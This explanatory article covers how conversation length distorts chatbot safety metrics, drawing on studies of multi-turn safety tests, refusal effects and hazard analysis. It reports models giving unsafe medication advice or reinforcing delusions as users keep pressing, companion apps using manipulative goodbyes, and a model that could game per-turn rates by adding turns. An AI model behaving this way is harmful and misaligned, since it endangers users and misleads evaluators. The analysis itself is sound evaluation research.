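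The data came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, seven showed a clear loss of 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The largest loss was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The January 2024 version lost 9.8 points. These models are old, and many users of the two sites were enthusiasts or testers, so the size of these losses may not apply to current products.

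The effect also depended on who was using the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in general WildChat traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained an estimated 8.2 points in the riskier sample, although the interval around that estimate included a loss. There, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same split, with users either escalating or stopping when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word.

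A refusal that ends a dangerous exchange helps partly by shortening the conversation, which leaves fewer chances for harm. Length is again a mediator, but this time of a benefit. A test that makes every conversation last ten turns removes that benefit, because it exposes the model to further attempts that many real users would not have made. The test can still show whether the model would resist someone who persists.

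A short conversation is not always a good outcome. The user may take the request to another chatbot, and the first model's logs would not show what happened there. Referrals to human help are also hard to interpret, because someone who stops chatting to call a crisis line and someone who gives up on getting help can leave transcripts of the same length.

Chatbots also differ in how long they keep suggesting that users seek human help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used scripted messages from a user with suicidal thoughts who turned down such referrals up to ten times. In 698 of 2,550 conversations, the chatbot was still making referrals at the end. In the rest, it eventually gave a reply that the judge classed as containing no referral. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept making referrals through an average of 9.33 of the ten refusals, fewer than its predecessor,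 Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because the user's messages were scripted, these results cannot show whether repeated referrals make real people leave sooner.

Some models can end a conversation themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the two models may do so as a last resort with persistently abusive users, or when a user explicitly asks. Anthropic instructs them not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The feature is meant for extreme cases, so it should have little effect on the average length of ordinary conversations.

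Models leaving early could have a large effect on conversation length in tests that give many models the option to leave. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025) found that many models leave conversations when they can, including some in which they do not refuse the request. A model's refusal rate therefore does not fully predict how often it would end a conversation early.

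Ending a chat may not end the user's exposure. With Claude, the user can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Suppose a person has 20 turns with a model, and each reply has a constant 1% chance of being harmful. A single 20-turn conversation has an 18.2% chance of containing a harmful reply. If the model ends the chat halfway and the person starts another, each 10-turn conversation has a 9.6% chance. This nearly halves the per-conversation rate, but the person's total risk is still 18.2%.

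### Users and topics that affect both length and risk

Length and harm can also rise together when neither causes the other. A distressed person may talk longer and also be more likely to receive a harmful reply, because the subject is difficult to handle well. Length then partly reflects who the users are. A topic such as health, which had some of the longest conversations in the Australian ChatGPT data, can also affect both length and harm.

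Users who send risky prompts sometimes have shorter conversations, though. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M data, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal from Koala-13B, an early open model, than after another reply. When Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap fell to 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the original gap arose because people who sent risky prompts tended to leave sooner whatever the model replied.

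Users can also affect the harm more directly. Yan and colleagues found that in ChatGPT conversations the toxicity of users' messages and of the model's replies tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.30 on two standard measures. These correlations do not show who influenced whom, but they are a reason not to attribute all the toxicity in a transcript to the model.

A factor that increases both conversation length and the rate of harmful replies distorts a comparison between models only if the models have different mixes of users. Suppose models C and D behave identically. Calm users have 5-turn conversations and get harmful replies in 0.5% of turns, while distressed users have 20-turn conversations and get them in 2% of turns. The only difference is that distressed users account for 10% of C's conversations and 40% of D's.

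| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 6.5 turns | 11 turns |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| Harmful replies, all turns pooled | 0.96% | 1.59% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply in the first 5 turns | 3.2% | 5.3% |

D looks worse on all three measures of harm, even though any given user would be equally safe with either model. Dividing by the number of turns or looking only at the first five turns does not solve the problem, because D still has more distressed users. Comparing the models separately for calm and distressed users would give the right answer here. Randomly assigning people to the two models would also work, because the mix of users would then differ only by chance.

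Distress is harder to classify if the model helps to cause it. A user may arrive calm, become distressed because the chatbot encourages a delusion, and then talk for longer. That distress is part of how the model causes harm, so adjusting for it would remove some of the model's effect. Evaluators therefore need to know what users were like before the conversation, or at least what they wrote in their first message, because an average over the whole transcript also reflects the model's influence.

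### When harm changes the length

Harm can also affect how long a conversation lasts. A user may leave after an offensive reply, or stay to argue with it. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people sent more messages when the chatbot pretended to restrain them, and many of them objected. Among the continued conversations that the researchers read from this group, 32.6% contained a negative reaction. One participant asked if the chatbot was threatening them.

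A reply that prolongs a conversation could also reduce later use. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people a goodbye and one of the replies, then asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 73.8 for the reply that pretended to restrain the user and 45.6 for a neutral reply. The hint of something left to say, which had kept people talking the longest, averaged 43.0, not significantly different from the neutral reply. These ratings measure intentions after reading a short exchange, but they suggest that some tactics lengthen one conversation and make future ones less likely, while others may lengthen it without that effect.

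In such cases, both the model and the harm affect the final length. One conversation may last 10 turns because nothing went wrong, and another because the user stayed to argue with a harmful reply. Matching recorded conversations by their final length can therefore make models that behave alike appear different, or hide a real difference.

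## Whether the risk of a harmful reply changes from turn to turn

Dividing the number of harmful replies by the number of turns removes the effect of length only if the risk is the same at every turn. Suppose 0.5% of a model's replies are harmful in the first ten turns of a conversation, and 2% after that. Its per-turn rate is 0.5% in 10-turn conversations, 1.25% in 20-turn conversations and about 1.6% in 40-turn conversations. The model behaves identically in all three cases, but longer conversations contain more of the riskier late turns. If the risk fell over time instead, longer conversations would lower the per-turn rate and make the model look safer.

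### Hazard and cumulative risk

The hazard at turn t, written h(t), is the probability that the first harmful reply comes at that turn, if none came before it. Cumulative risk at turn k is the probability of at least one harmful reply within the first k turns. A conversation stays free of harm only by getting through every turn, so:

cumulative risk at turn k = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

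If every hazard equals p, this becomes the constant-rate formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports counts from which a reader can calculate both quantities. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in different words, for example as a hypothetical question. Eight models received the same user messages, producing 4,000 three-turn conversations. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave guidance the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose, even if it also contained a warning.

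| Turn | Conversations with no unsafe reply so far | First unsafe reply at this turn | Hazard | Cumulative risk | Share of all replies that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% | 71.6% | 53.1% |

The hazard is the third column divided by the second. The cumulative risk is the total number of first unsafe replies through that turn, divided by all 4,000 conversations.

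The last column differs from the hazard because it also counts replies in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply. At turn 3, 1,897 of the 2,122 unsafe replies came from such conversations, so the share of unsafe replies is more than three times the hazard.

In these data, 71.6% of conversations contain an unsafe reply. The constant-rate formula gives about 60%, which is too low, when it uses the first-turn rate of 26.4%. It gives about 86%, which is too high, when it uses the 47.5% rate over all 12,000 replies.

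Two models compared at the same number of turns can also swap ranks as conversations get longer, but only if the risk per turn changes for at least one of them. On the first turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies in 25.8% of conversations and GPT-5.4 Mini in 33.8%. Within three turns, 97.2% of Gemini's conversations contained an unsafe reply, compared with 80.8% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

Some evaluators report when failures occurred but not how many dialogues were still safe at each turn, so the hazard can't be calculated. Among the seven-turn dialogues that *CompanionSafe* classed as unsafe, 16.4% first became unsafe at turn 1, 40.0% at turns 2 or 3, 27.6% at turns 4 or 5, and 15.9% at turns 6 or 7. The risk could have risen or fallen over these turns, depending on what share of all dialogues became unsafe. If 90% did, the chance that a dialogue that was still safe would become unsafe would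 have risen from 42% over turns 2 and 3 to 59% over turns 6 and 7. If only 30% did, it would have fallen from 13% to 6%.

### Tests in which replies became less safe

Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran the longest conversations in this group of studies, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information on building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

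Salmani and Lewis measure depth in messages after the opening prompt, so their depth 11 is turn 6 and their depth 101 is turn 51. Across the six combinations of model and request, 85% to 100% of replies were safe at turn 1, 38% to 61% at turn 6, and 15% to 44% at turn 51. Most of the decline came by turn 6. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies fell from 90% at turn 1 to 46% at turn 6, then fell another 18 points by turn 51.

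The figures for turn 6 come from an experiment in which both sides wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed all the resulting branches. For turn 51, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The samples are large, but they cover only two requests, so they cannot show how common such a decline is.

The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the percentages correspond to the last column of the table above, and a reader cannot calculate a hazard from them. They do set a minimum for the cumulative risk. Gemma-4-26B gave an unsafe reply at turn 51 in 85% of its medical conversations, so at least 85% of those conversations contained one by then.

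Salmani and Lewis warn against treating length alone as the cause, because the user's repeated requests and the model's earlier replies also accumulate with each turn. They checked whether the simulated user was becoming more aggressive. The classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe as the conversations went on, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This is evidence that increasingly blatant requests don't fully explain the decline, although a user can still pursue a harmful aim through harmless-looking messages. The classifier may also have rated late replies more harshly because of the conversation around them.

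OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, whose safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI can see far more long conversations than outside researchers can, and it had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. However, it gave no figures for how quickly the risk rises or in how many conversations.

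### Long conversations without pressure

Length has much less effect when the earlier conversation is unrelated to the risk. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 test messages in which a user makes a doubtful claim, and measured how often a model agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim. They tested each message alone and after various fixed texts, so the same model received the same claim with and without a long history.

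One of these texts, a 32,000-token conversation (roughly 24,000 English words) about mathematics, science and coding, lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points on average. A conversation of the same length that revealed a user's personal characteristics raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that user was not the one in the test message. The largest increase, 6.97 points, came from a single paragraph describing the user, placed directly before the test message.

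Neutral text also weakened the influence of what came before it. When the mathematics and science conversation came between the description and the test message, adding the description raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.87 points. In a safety test, this could make replies safer or more harmful, because the early part of a conversation may contain a bad influence on the model or a warning sign that should affect its later replies.

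The factual-question test in *Is Length Really A Liability?* also varied what the earlier turns contained: procedural confirmations, talk related to the question, similar talk built around invented names, or hints towards the wrong answer. Testing three models with each type of content gave 12 combinations. As conversations got longer, accuracy rose in eight of these, showed no clear change in three and fell in one.

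The exception was Qwen2.5-7B after misleading hints. It became less accurate and less likely to answer "I don't know" as the conversation got longer, so more of its answers were confidently wrong. All three models are small and old by current standards, and answering trivia differs from refusing a dangerous request. Still, the results show that extra turns do not always make a model less reliable.

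### Position, content and pressure

Differences in what the added turns contained explain much of the disagreement among these studies. As a conversation grows, each reply comes later and follows more text, and the user may push harder. Salmani and Lewis let all three change together, whereas the tests with neutral text changed little except the reply's position.

| What the earlier turns contained | Study | Effect |
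|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mathematics, science and coding | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points |
| A user's personal characteristics | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Inappropriate agreement rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points |
| Procedural confirmations | *Is Length Really A Liability?* | Accuracy rose in all three models |
| Hints towards a wrong answer | *Is Length Really A Liability?* | Accuracy rose in one model, fell in one and did not clearly change in one |
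| Repeated pursuit of a harmful request | Salmani and Lewis | Safe replies fell by 56 to 78 points by turn 51 |

The studies measure different failures in different models, so their effect sizes cannot be compared. But the pattern suggests that how late a turn comes in the conversation matters less than what the user has done in the turns before it.

The user's latest message can also matter a great deal. Jamil and Schmitt compared seven kinds of follow-up in conversations that had begun with a safe reply. At turn 2, questions about getting medication from a pharmacy led to unsafe replies in 21.5% of cases, compared with 79.9% for questions about what other people do. The scenarios behind the two kinds of question may also have differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

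The influence of the model's own earlier replies is harder to isolate. In the same data, 88.8% of conversations with an unsafe first reply had an unsafe reply at turn 2, compared with 53.7% of those with a safe first reply. One unsafe reply may make the next more likely because the model continues in the same way. But both replies may instead be unsafe because the scenario is harder or the model is weaker. Jamil and Schmitt suggest giving every model the same safe first reply, which would separate the effect of the follow-up from that of the model's own first reply.

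The evidence for a large decline in safety comes only from conversations in which the user applies pressure, for example by spending 50 turns asking for a weapon. It therefore doesn't show that risk rises in ordinary conversations of the same length, such as 50 turns spent debugging a program.

### The shape of the hazard

Survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event, can estimate how hazards change. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied it to conversations in which nine models first answered a factual question correctly. A user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. The event was the model's first wrong answer.

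Li and colleagues conclude that the hazard accelerates over the eight rounds. Their main evidence is that statistical models in which each factor stretches or shortens the time to failure predicted the outcomes better than the Cox model, a standard alternative, with a prediction error of about 0.18 against 0.34. This is indirect evidence for acceleration, because the Cox model also lets the hazard vary over time. Dividing the number of first failures in each round by the number of conversations still correct at that point would show more directly how the hazard changes.

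Li and colleagues also found that the hazard was much higher after an abrupt change in content from one user message to the next. A larger total change over the conversation appeared to be protective, which they interpret as the model adapting. That interpretation is doubtful. The total grows with every round that a conversation survives, so a high total may be a result of long survival rather than its cause. The same paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the highest total change as high-risk, with a median of only 4.2 rounds before failure.

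Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found a very different pattern in 84,540 runs of a test based on the marshmallow experiment with children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could keep waiting for two marshmallows or take one, which ended the run and counted as a failure. Agents failed at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at any step in 17.6%, so the hazard after the first step averaged about 0.7% per step. If the hazard had stayed at its first-step level, 72% of runs would have failed.

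The models also differed in ways that the pooled figures don't show. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a period of high risk early and another late. These patterns may not carry over to safety failures, because eating an imaginary marshmallow is harmless and the simulated setting was the same at every step. But they show that one correction for length would not suit every model.

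Two models with the same average can behave differently from turn to turn. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a trusting user who was open to delusions and conspiracy theories. Research assistants entered its messages on the ordinary ChatGPT website for 20 turns and graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3.

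ChatGPT-4o averaged 0.81 referrals to outside help per turn, and ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.85. ChatGPT-4o made most of its referrals early, with a peak at turn 4, whereas ChatGPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. Kirgis and colleagues consider ChatGPT-5's pattern better because a user who persists in a delusion needs help more as the conversation goes on. A five-turn test would have favoured ChatGPT-4o on this measure.

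A short test would also have missed most of the difference in harmful behaviour. The two models reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. Over all 20 turns, ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.57 for this behaviour and ChatGPT-5 averaged 1.06. With only 14 conversations per model on the website, exactly how each model's behaviour changed from turn to turn is uncertain. The simulated user was also told to let the chatbot lead, so some of the later difference may come from how each model had already influenced the user.

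### When the hazard falls because risky conversations drop out

A pooled hazard can fall even if no conversation becomes safer. Suppose 10% of conversations have a 10% risk of a harmful reply at every turn, and the rest have no risk. On the first turn, 1% of conversations get a harmful reply. Each turn removes some of the risky conversations from the group with no harmful reply so far, but none of the others, so the average risk in that group falls.

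| Turn | Risky share of conversations still free of harm | Hazard | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if every conversation had a constant 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 0.68% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 0.41% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 8.8% | 18.2% |

After 20 turns without a harmful reply, the hazard at the next turn is about 0.13%. This is a fair estimate when nothing else is known about the conversation. But if the conversation is one of the risky ones, the chance that its next reply is harmful is still 10%. About 88% of the risky conversations produce a harmful reply within 20 turns, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 8.8%.

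Whether the per-turn rate also falls depends on the stopping rule. If conversations continue after a harmful reply, 1% of replies at each turn are harmful, so the per-turn rate is the same at any length. If conversations end at the first harmful reply, the pooled rate is 0.83% in a test of up to five turns and 0.47% in a test of up to 20, so the longer test would make the same model look almost twice as safe.

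This kind of sorting may explain part of the early peak in the marshmallow test. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents to act as children, and their odds of failing at a given step were 8.65 times those of agents told to act as adults. Pooling such different groups produces a falling hazard even if the risk within each group is constant.

The medication data show the effect more clearly. The pooled hazard fell from 53.8% at turn 2 to 16.5% at turn 3, but the mix of models had also changed. Grok 4.3 supplied an eighth of the original conversations and almost a quarter of those still without an unsafe reply at turn 3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from an eighth to 3%. Weighting the models equally gives an average hazard of 26.4% at turn 3. The hazard also fell within each of the eight models, but that could reflect the same sorting among scenarios, with the harder ones drawing unsafe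 replies first.

Sorting can hide a rise in risk but cannot produce one, because if the hazard were constant or falling in every conversation, the pooled hazard could not rise. The increase from 26.4% at turn 1 to 53.8% at turn 2 therefore means that the risk rose in at least some conversations, because of either the follow-up messages or the earlier part of the conversation.

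## Choosing between rates per turn, per conversation and per user

A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another needs to know how each tends to reply. Someone choosing a chatbot for a clinic needs to know how likely a conversation is to go wrong. A health authority wants to know how many people get a harmful reply in a week, and a regulator may ask how much harm a deployment causes in total. The ranking of two models can change from one of these questions to the next.

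Suppose again that 2% of model A's replies are harmful and its conversations last 5 turns, while 1% of model B's replies are harmful and its conversations last 20 turns. Suppose also that A has 1 million weekly users, each with five conversations a week, and B has 4 million, each with one.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of replies is harmful? | 2% | 1% | A |
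| What share of conversations contains a harmful reply? | 9.6% | 18.2% | B |
| What share of users gets one in a week? | 39.7% | 18.2% | A |
| How many people is that? | 397,000 | 728,000 | B |
| How many harmful replies does the deployment produce in a week? | 500,000 | 800,000 | B |

Every row is correct. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing this table could make either model look safer. It is better to choose the measure beforehand, based on the decision it will inform.

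### Rates per turn

The per-turn rate suits a developer comparing models because it doesn't penalize a model for heavy use. If people use a chatbot twice as much and its behavior doesn't change, the number of harmful replies doubles but the per-turn rate stays the same.

Developers often report safety as a rate per response. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the share of outputs that do not break the company's content policies. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's results for long simulated conversations about self-harm. Newer models followed the safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

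The failure rate per reply fell from 14% with the earlier model to 1% with the newer ones, a 14-fold reduction. If each reply failed independently at these rates, the share of 20-turn conversations with at least one failure would fall from 95.1% to 18.2%, about a fivefold reduction. These shares are probably too high, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. But a reader who sees a 99% success rate could easily assume that 99% of conversations go well.

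The main objection to the per-turn rate is that it misses harm that works by keeping people talking, such as the manipulative replies some companion apps give when users say goodbye. A model can also lower its rate just by adding turns. If it asked one harmless question before each answer, it would double its turns and halve its per-turn rate while giving the same number of harmful replies.

A judge can label manipulative goodbyes as harmful in themselves, which lets a per-turn rate count them, but only when the tactic is visible in a single reply. Harm can also build up through replies that each look acceptable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can happen without any overtly unsafe text, so a per-turn rate cannot detect them. Reporting the number of turns per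 user beside it would at least show whether use was growing.

### Rates per conversation

The per-conversation rate is closer to what a user experiences. Someone who gets one dangerous answer in a conversation about medication may act on it, even if the other nineteen answers are good.

Morrin and colleagues, most of them clinicians, argue in *JMIR Mental Health* that the basic unit of a mental-health evaluation should be the whole dialogue, because some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. A test that grades only one reply, or only the last, cannot show when the trouble began or how it grew. They compare such a test to an alcohol programme that reaches only people who are already visibly jaundiced. Medical schools, by contrast, judge a trainee doctor on a whole interview with an actor.

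Beyond a single verdict per conversation, they propose that evaluators report how many turns pass before the first sign of risk, how a user's certainty shifts, and whether the chatbot keeps offering help. One existing test, Psychosis-bench, does some of this over 12 turns. It scores replies for confirming a delusion and for enabling harm, each from 0 to 2, and records offers of help. Two conversations with the same worst turn can have very different records if the chatbot corrects itself in one and gets steadily worse in the other.

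The article is a viewpoint with no new data on whether trajectories predict harm to users better than simpler scores do. Trajectories are also harder to turn into a ranking. Morrin and colleagues accept that tests of single outputs remain essential for acute hazards, where one reply can cause serious harm.

Any per-conversation rate depends on where a conversation is cut, as in the earlier example of a model that ends a chat halfway. The distortion can be much larger between products. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a companion app that keeps 1,000 turns in a single thread has a per-conversation rate of 63.2%, while an app whose users start a new chat every 20 turns has a rate of 2.0%.

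Evaluators can reduce this problem by splitting every product's records into conversations by the same rule, such as starting a new conversation after an hour of silence. The rule is still arbitrary, but it is the same for both models. It does not help with harm that develops over weeks, because no single conversation contains it. Morrin and colleagues' argument therefore also supports following each user over time. They suggest asking people after a chat how certain they feel and how much they want to continue, and linking donated transcripts to health records.

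### Rates per user

A per-user rate counts people, as public health statistics do. It includes the effect of returning to a chatbot every day, and it doesn't change when someone splits one long chat into ten short ones. It requires data on how often real people return, which simulations cannot supply. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between AI models and users in crisis, but even a test of that size cannot show how many such conversations a person has in a week.

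Critics can object that a per-user rate mixes a model's behaviour with how much people use it. The share of users who get a harmful reply rises when people use the model more often, though not simply because there are more users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If 0.1% of replies are harmful and every user goes from 20 turns a week to 40, the weekly share of users who get a harmful reply rises from 2.0% to 3.9%, even though the model has not changed.

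The increase matters to a health authority because 19 more people per 1,000 got a harmful reply, whatever the reason. It is misleading only when someone presents it as evidence that the model got worse, and reporting a per-turn rate beside it would prevent that mistake.

A per-user rate also needs a time window. If 0.07% of users are affected each week, the share affected over a year could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week and everyone keeps using the product.

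### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from October 2025 in two units, so readers can see how much the unit matters.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

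Signs of psychosis or mania appear seven times as common among users as among messages. If both figures cover the same week and use the same criteria, they are linked by this relation:

share of messages ÷ share of users = flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user

The left side is about one-seventh, so if the average user accounted for 70 messages a week, a flagged user would have about 10 flagged messages. The estimate is rough because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%.

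The two figures for suicide use different criteria, so they cannot be compared in this way. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Under the stricter criterion, the share of messages would probably be below 0.05%, and the gap between the two shares would be wider.

All these figures describe signs in users, so they measure how often the model faces a situation in which a bad reply could be especially harmful. They would be the same if ChatGPT had answered every message perfectly, because they don't count the model's failures.

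To estimate the number of failures, a reader would also need the share of these messages that got a bad reply. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but does not give the rate before or after. It reports that the updated model met its standards in 92% of cases on a mental-health test, against 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI selected those cases because models were likely to fail on them, so multiplying the 8% failure rate by the prevalence figures would not give a meaningful estimate for ordinary use.

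Converting the shares into numbers of people changes the impression again. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% meant about 560,000 people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opened with "Millions of people", referring to signs of emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those groups was 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, so "millions" is fair unless the groups overlap heavily, though few readers would have guessed it from "0.03% of messages".

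OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If the share with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, user growth alone would have raised the number of people with these signs to at least 700,000. A total like this helps in deciding how many reviewers to hire or how much to spend on safeguards, and a total of harmful replies serves a similar purpose if it gives severe ones more weight. Totals are a poor way to rank models, because the most popular model will usually have the highest total. A regulator would also need to know what the people with these signs would have done without the chatbot.

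### Total and direct effects

The total effect of using model B instead of model A is the whole difference in harm, including any harm caused by longer use. The direct effect is the difference that would remain if conversations with both models had the same number of turns.

If the models cause the difference in length, the total effect of using B instead of A is to raise the share of conversations with a harmful reply from 9.6% to 18.2%. If conversations with both models lasted 20 turns, the shares would be 33.2% for A and 18.2% for B, so the direct effect of B is a reduction of 15 percentage points.

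*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines total and direct effects for medical studies with competing events. A competing event makes the event of interest impossible, as death from heart disease rules out a later death from prostate cancer. In a chat, the user's departure is a competing event because the model can no longer give a harmful reply in that conversation. The total effect is the difference in harmful replies when users leave as they normally do, while the direct effect is the difference there would be if nobody left before a given turn.

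A total effect can be misleading when reported alone. In an extreme example from Young and colleagues, a prostate cancer treatment immediately kills every patient through heart disease. Nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so the total effect makes it look protective against prostate cancer death. Similarly, a chatbot that drove everyone away after one turn could have an excellent per-conversation rate. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the treatment's effect on the competing event, which for chatbots means reporting how long conversations last and why they end.

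How a conversation ends could itself be harmful. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that an abrupt refusal is harmless, since people whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to have worse outcomes. They add that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule causes harm. Still, an evaluator who counts every early exit as safe may overlook harm.

Direct effects have a different weakness, because their meaning is clear only if someone can specify how to remove the competing event. Young and colleagues give the example of infections caught in hospital, where discharge is a competing event. A hospital could delay some discharges, but it could not realistically keep every recovered patient. Similarly, a tester can make a simulated user stay for 20 turns, but nobody could reasonably make all real users stay that long.

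Product design can shorten real conversations more easily than it can lengthen them. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats in 2023. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT showed a break reminder. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have stopped without the reminder. A direct effect over the first few turns is easier to interpret for real users than one over 50 turns, because fewer people would have to stay longer than they wanted.

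| Measure | Effect it approximates | When |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn rate | Direct | Users are comparable, and either the risk per turn is constant or lengths are equal |
| Share of conversations with harm by a fixed turn | Direct, up to that turn | Users are comparable and every conversation reaches that turn |
| Per-conversation rate at natural lengths | Total, for one conversation | Users are comparable and the same rule separates conversations |
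| Per-user rate over a week | Total, including return visits | Users are comparable and the time window is the same |

The table omits total counts because they also depend on how many people use each model. It omits hazards because the models influence who remains in the comparison. Even if an experiment assigns users to models at random, those still talking at turn 15 without a harmful reply may differ between the models. Young and colleagues conclude that differences between hazards generally cannot be interpreted as causal effects, and they define both the total and the direct effect through cumulative risk instead.

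### The precedent of drug trials

Drug researchers face a similar choice because patients in a trial often take treatments for different lengths of time. The researchers can report the share of patients who had a side effect, which resembles a per-conversation or per-user rate, or the number of side effects per patient-year, which resembles a per-turn rate.

*Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio* (Bender and Beckmann, 2019) describes a trial in which these measures disagreed. The trial compared enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug, with a placebo. Patients stayed in treatment until their disease progressed or safety concerns arose, so the median follow-up for side effects was 17.1 months with the drug and only 5.4 months with the placebo. The table shows the results for hot flashes, counting only each patient's first.

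| Measure | Enzalutamide | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 20.0% | 7.9% | 2.52 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 14.7 | 12.4 | 1.19 |
| Hazard ratio | | | 2.29 |

The ratio of 2.52 could have come simply from the drug group's longer follow-up. Dividing by patient-years left a difference that was not statistically significant, but it hid most of the drug's apparent effect because the risk of a first hot flash was highest early in treatment. The placebo group's short follow-up covered mainly those early months, while many later months with little risk lowered the drug group's rate. Comparing patients at the same time since the start of treatment gave a hazard ratio of 2.29.

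Bender and Beckmann used simulations to derive a rule of thumb for readers who have only summary data. They advise against using the ratio of events per patient-year when one group's average follow-up is less than half the other's, unless the risk is known to be constant. A's conversations are a quarter as long as B's, so by the same standard the ratio of their per-turn rates would be unreliable if the risk changed from turn to turn.

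In *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events*, Unkel, Amiri and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should decide what to estimate before choosing a method. Drug regulators usually count side effects that occur during treatment. The bodies that assess a drug's benefit for a health system prefer to count them until the end of the study, even after a patient stops or switches treatment. A third option is to estimate what would have happened if nobody had stopped treatment. For chatbots, these correspond roughly to harm during a conversation, harm to the person over a longer period, and harm at equal conversation length.

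A numerical example from Unkel and colleagues applies directly to chatbots. Suppose that each turn with model E has a 2% chance of producing the first harmful reply and a 2% chance that the user leaves before one occurs. Half of E's conversations will eventually contain a harmful reply. Model F has only a 1% chance per turn of producing the first harmful reply, but it is so engaging that the chance of the user leaving first falls to 0.5%. Two-thirds of F's conversations will eventually contain a harmful reply. Within the first 20 turns, however, only 17.4% of F's conversations will, compared with 27.9% of E's.

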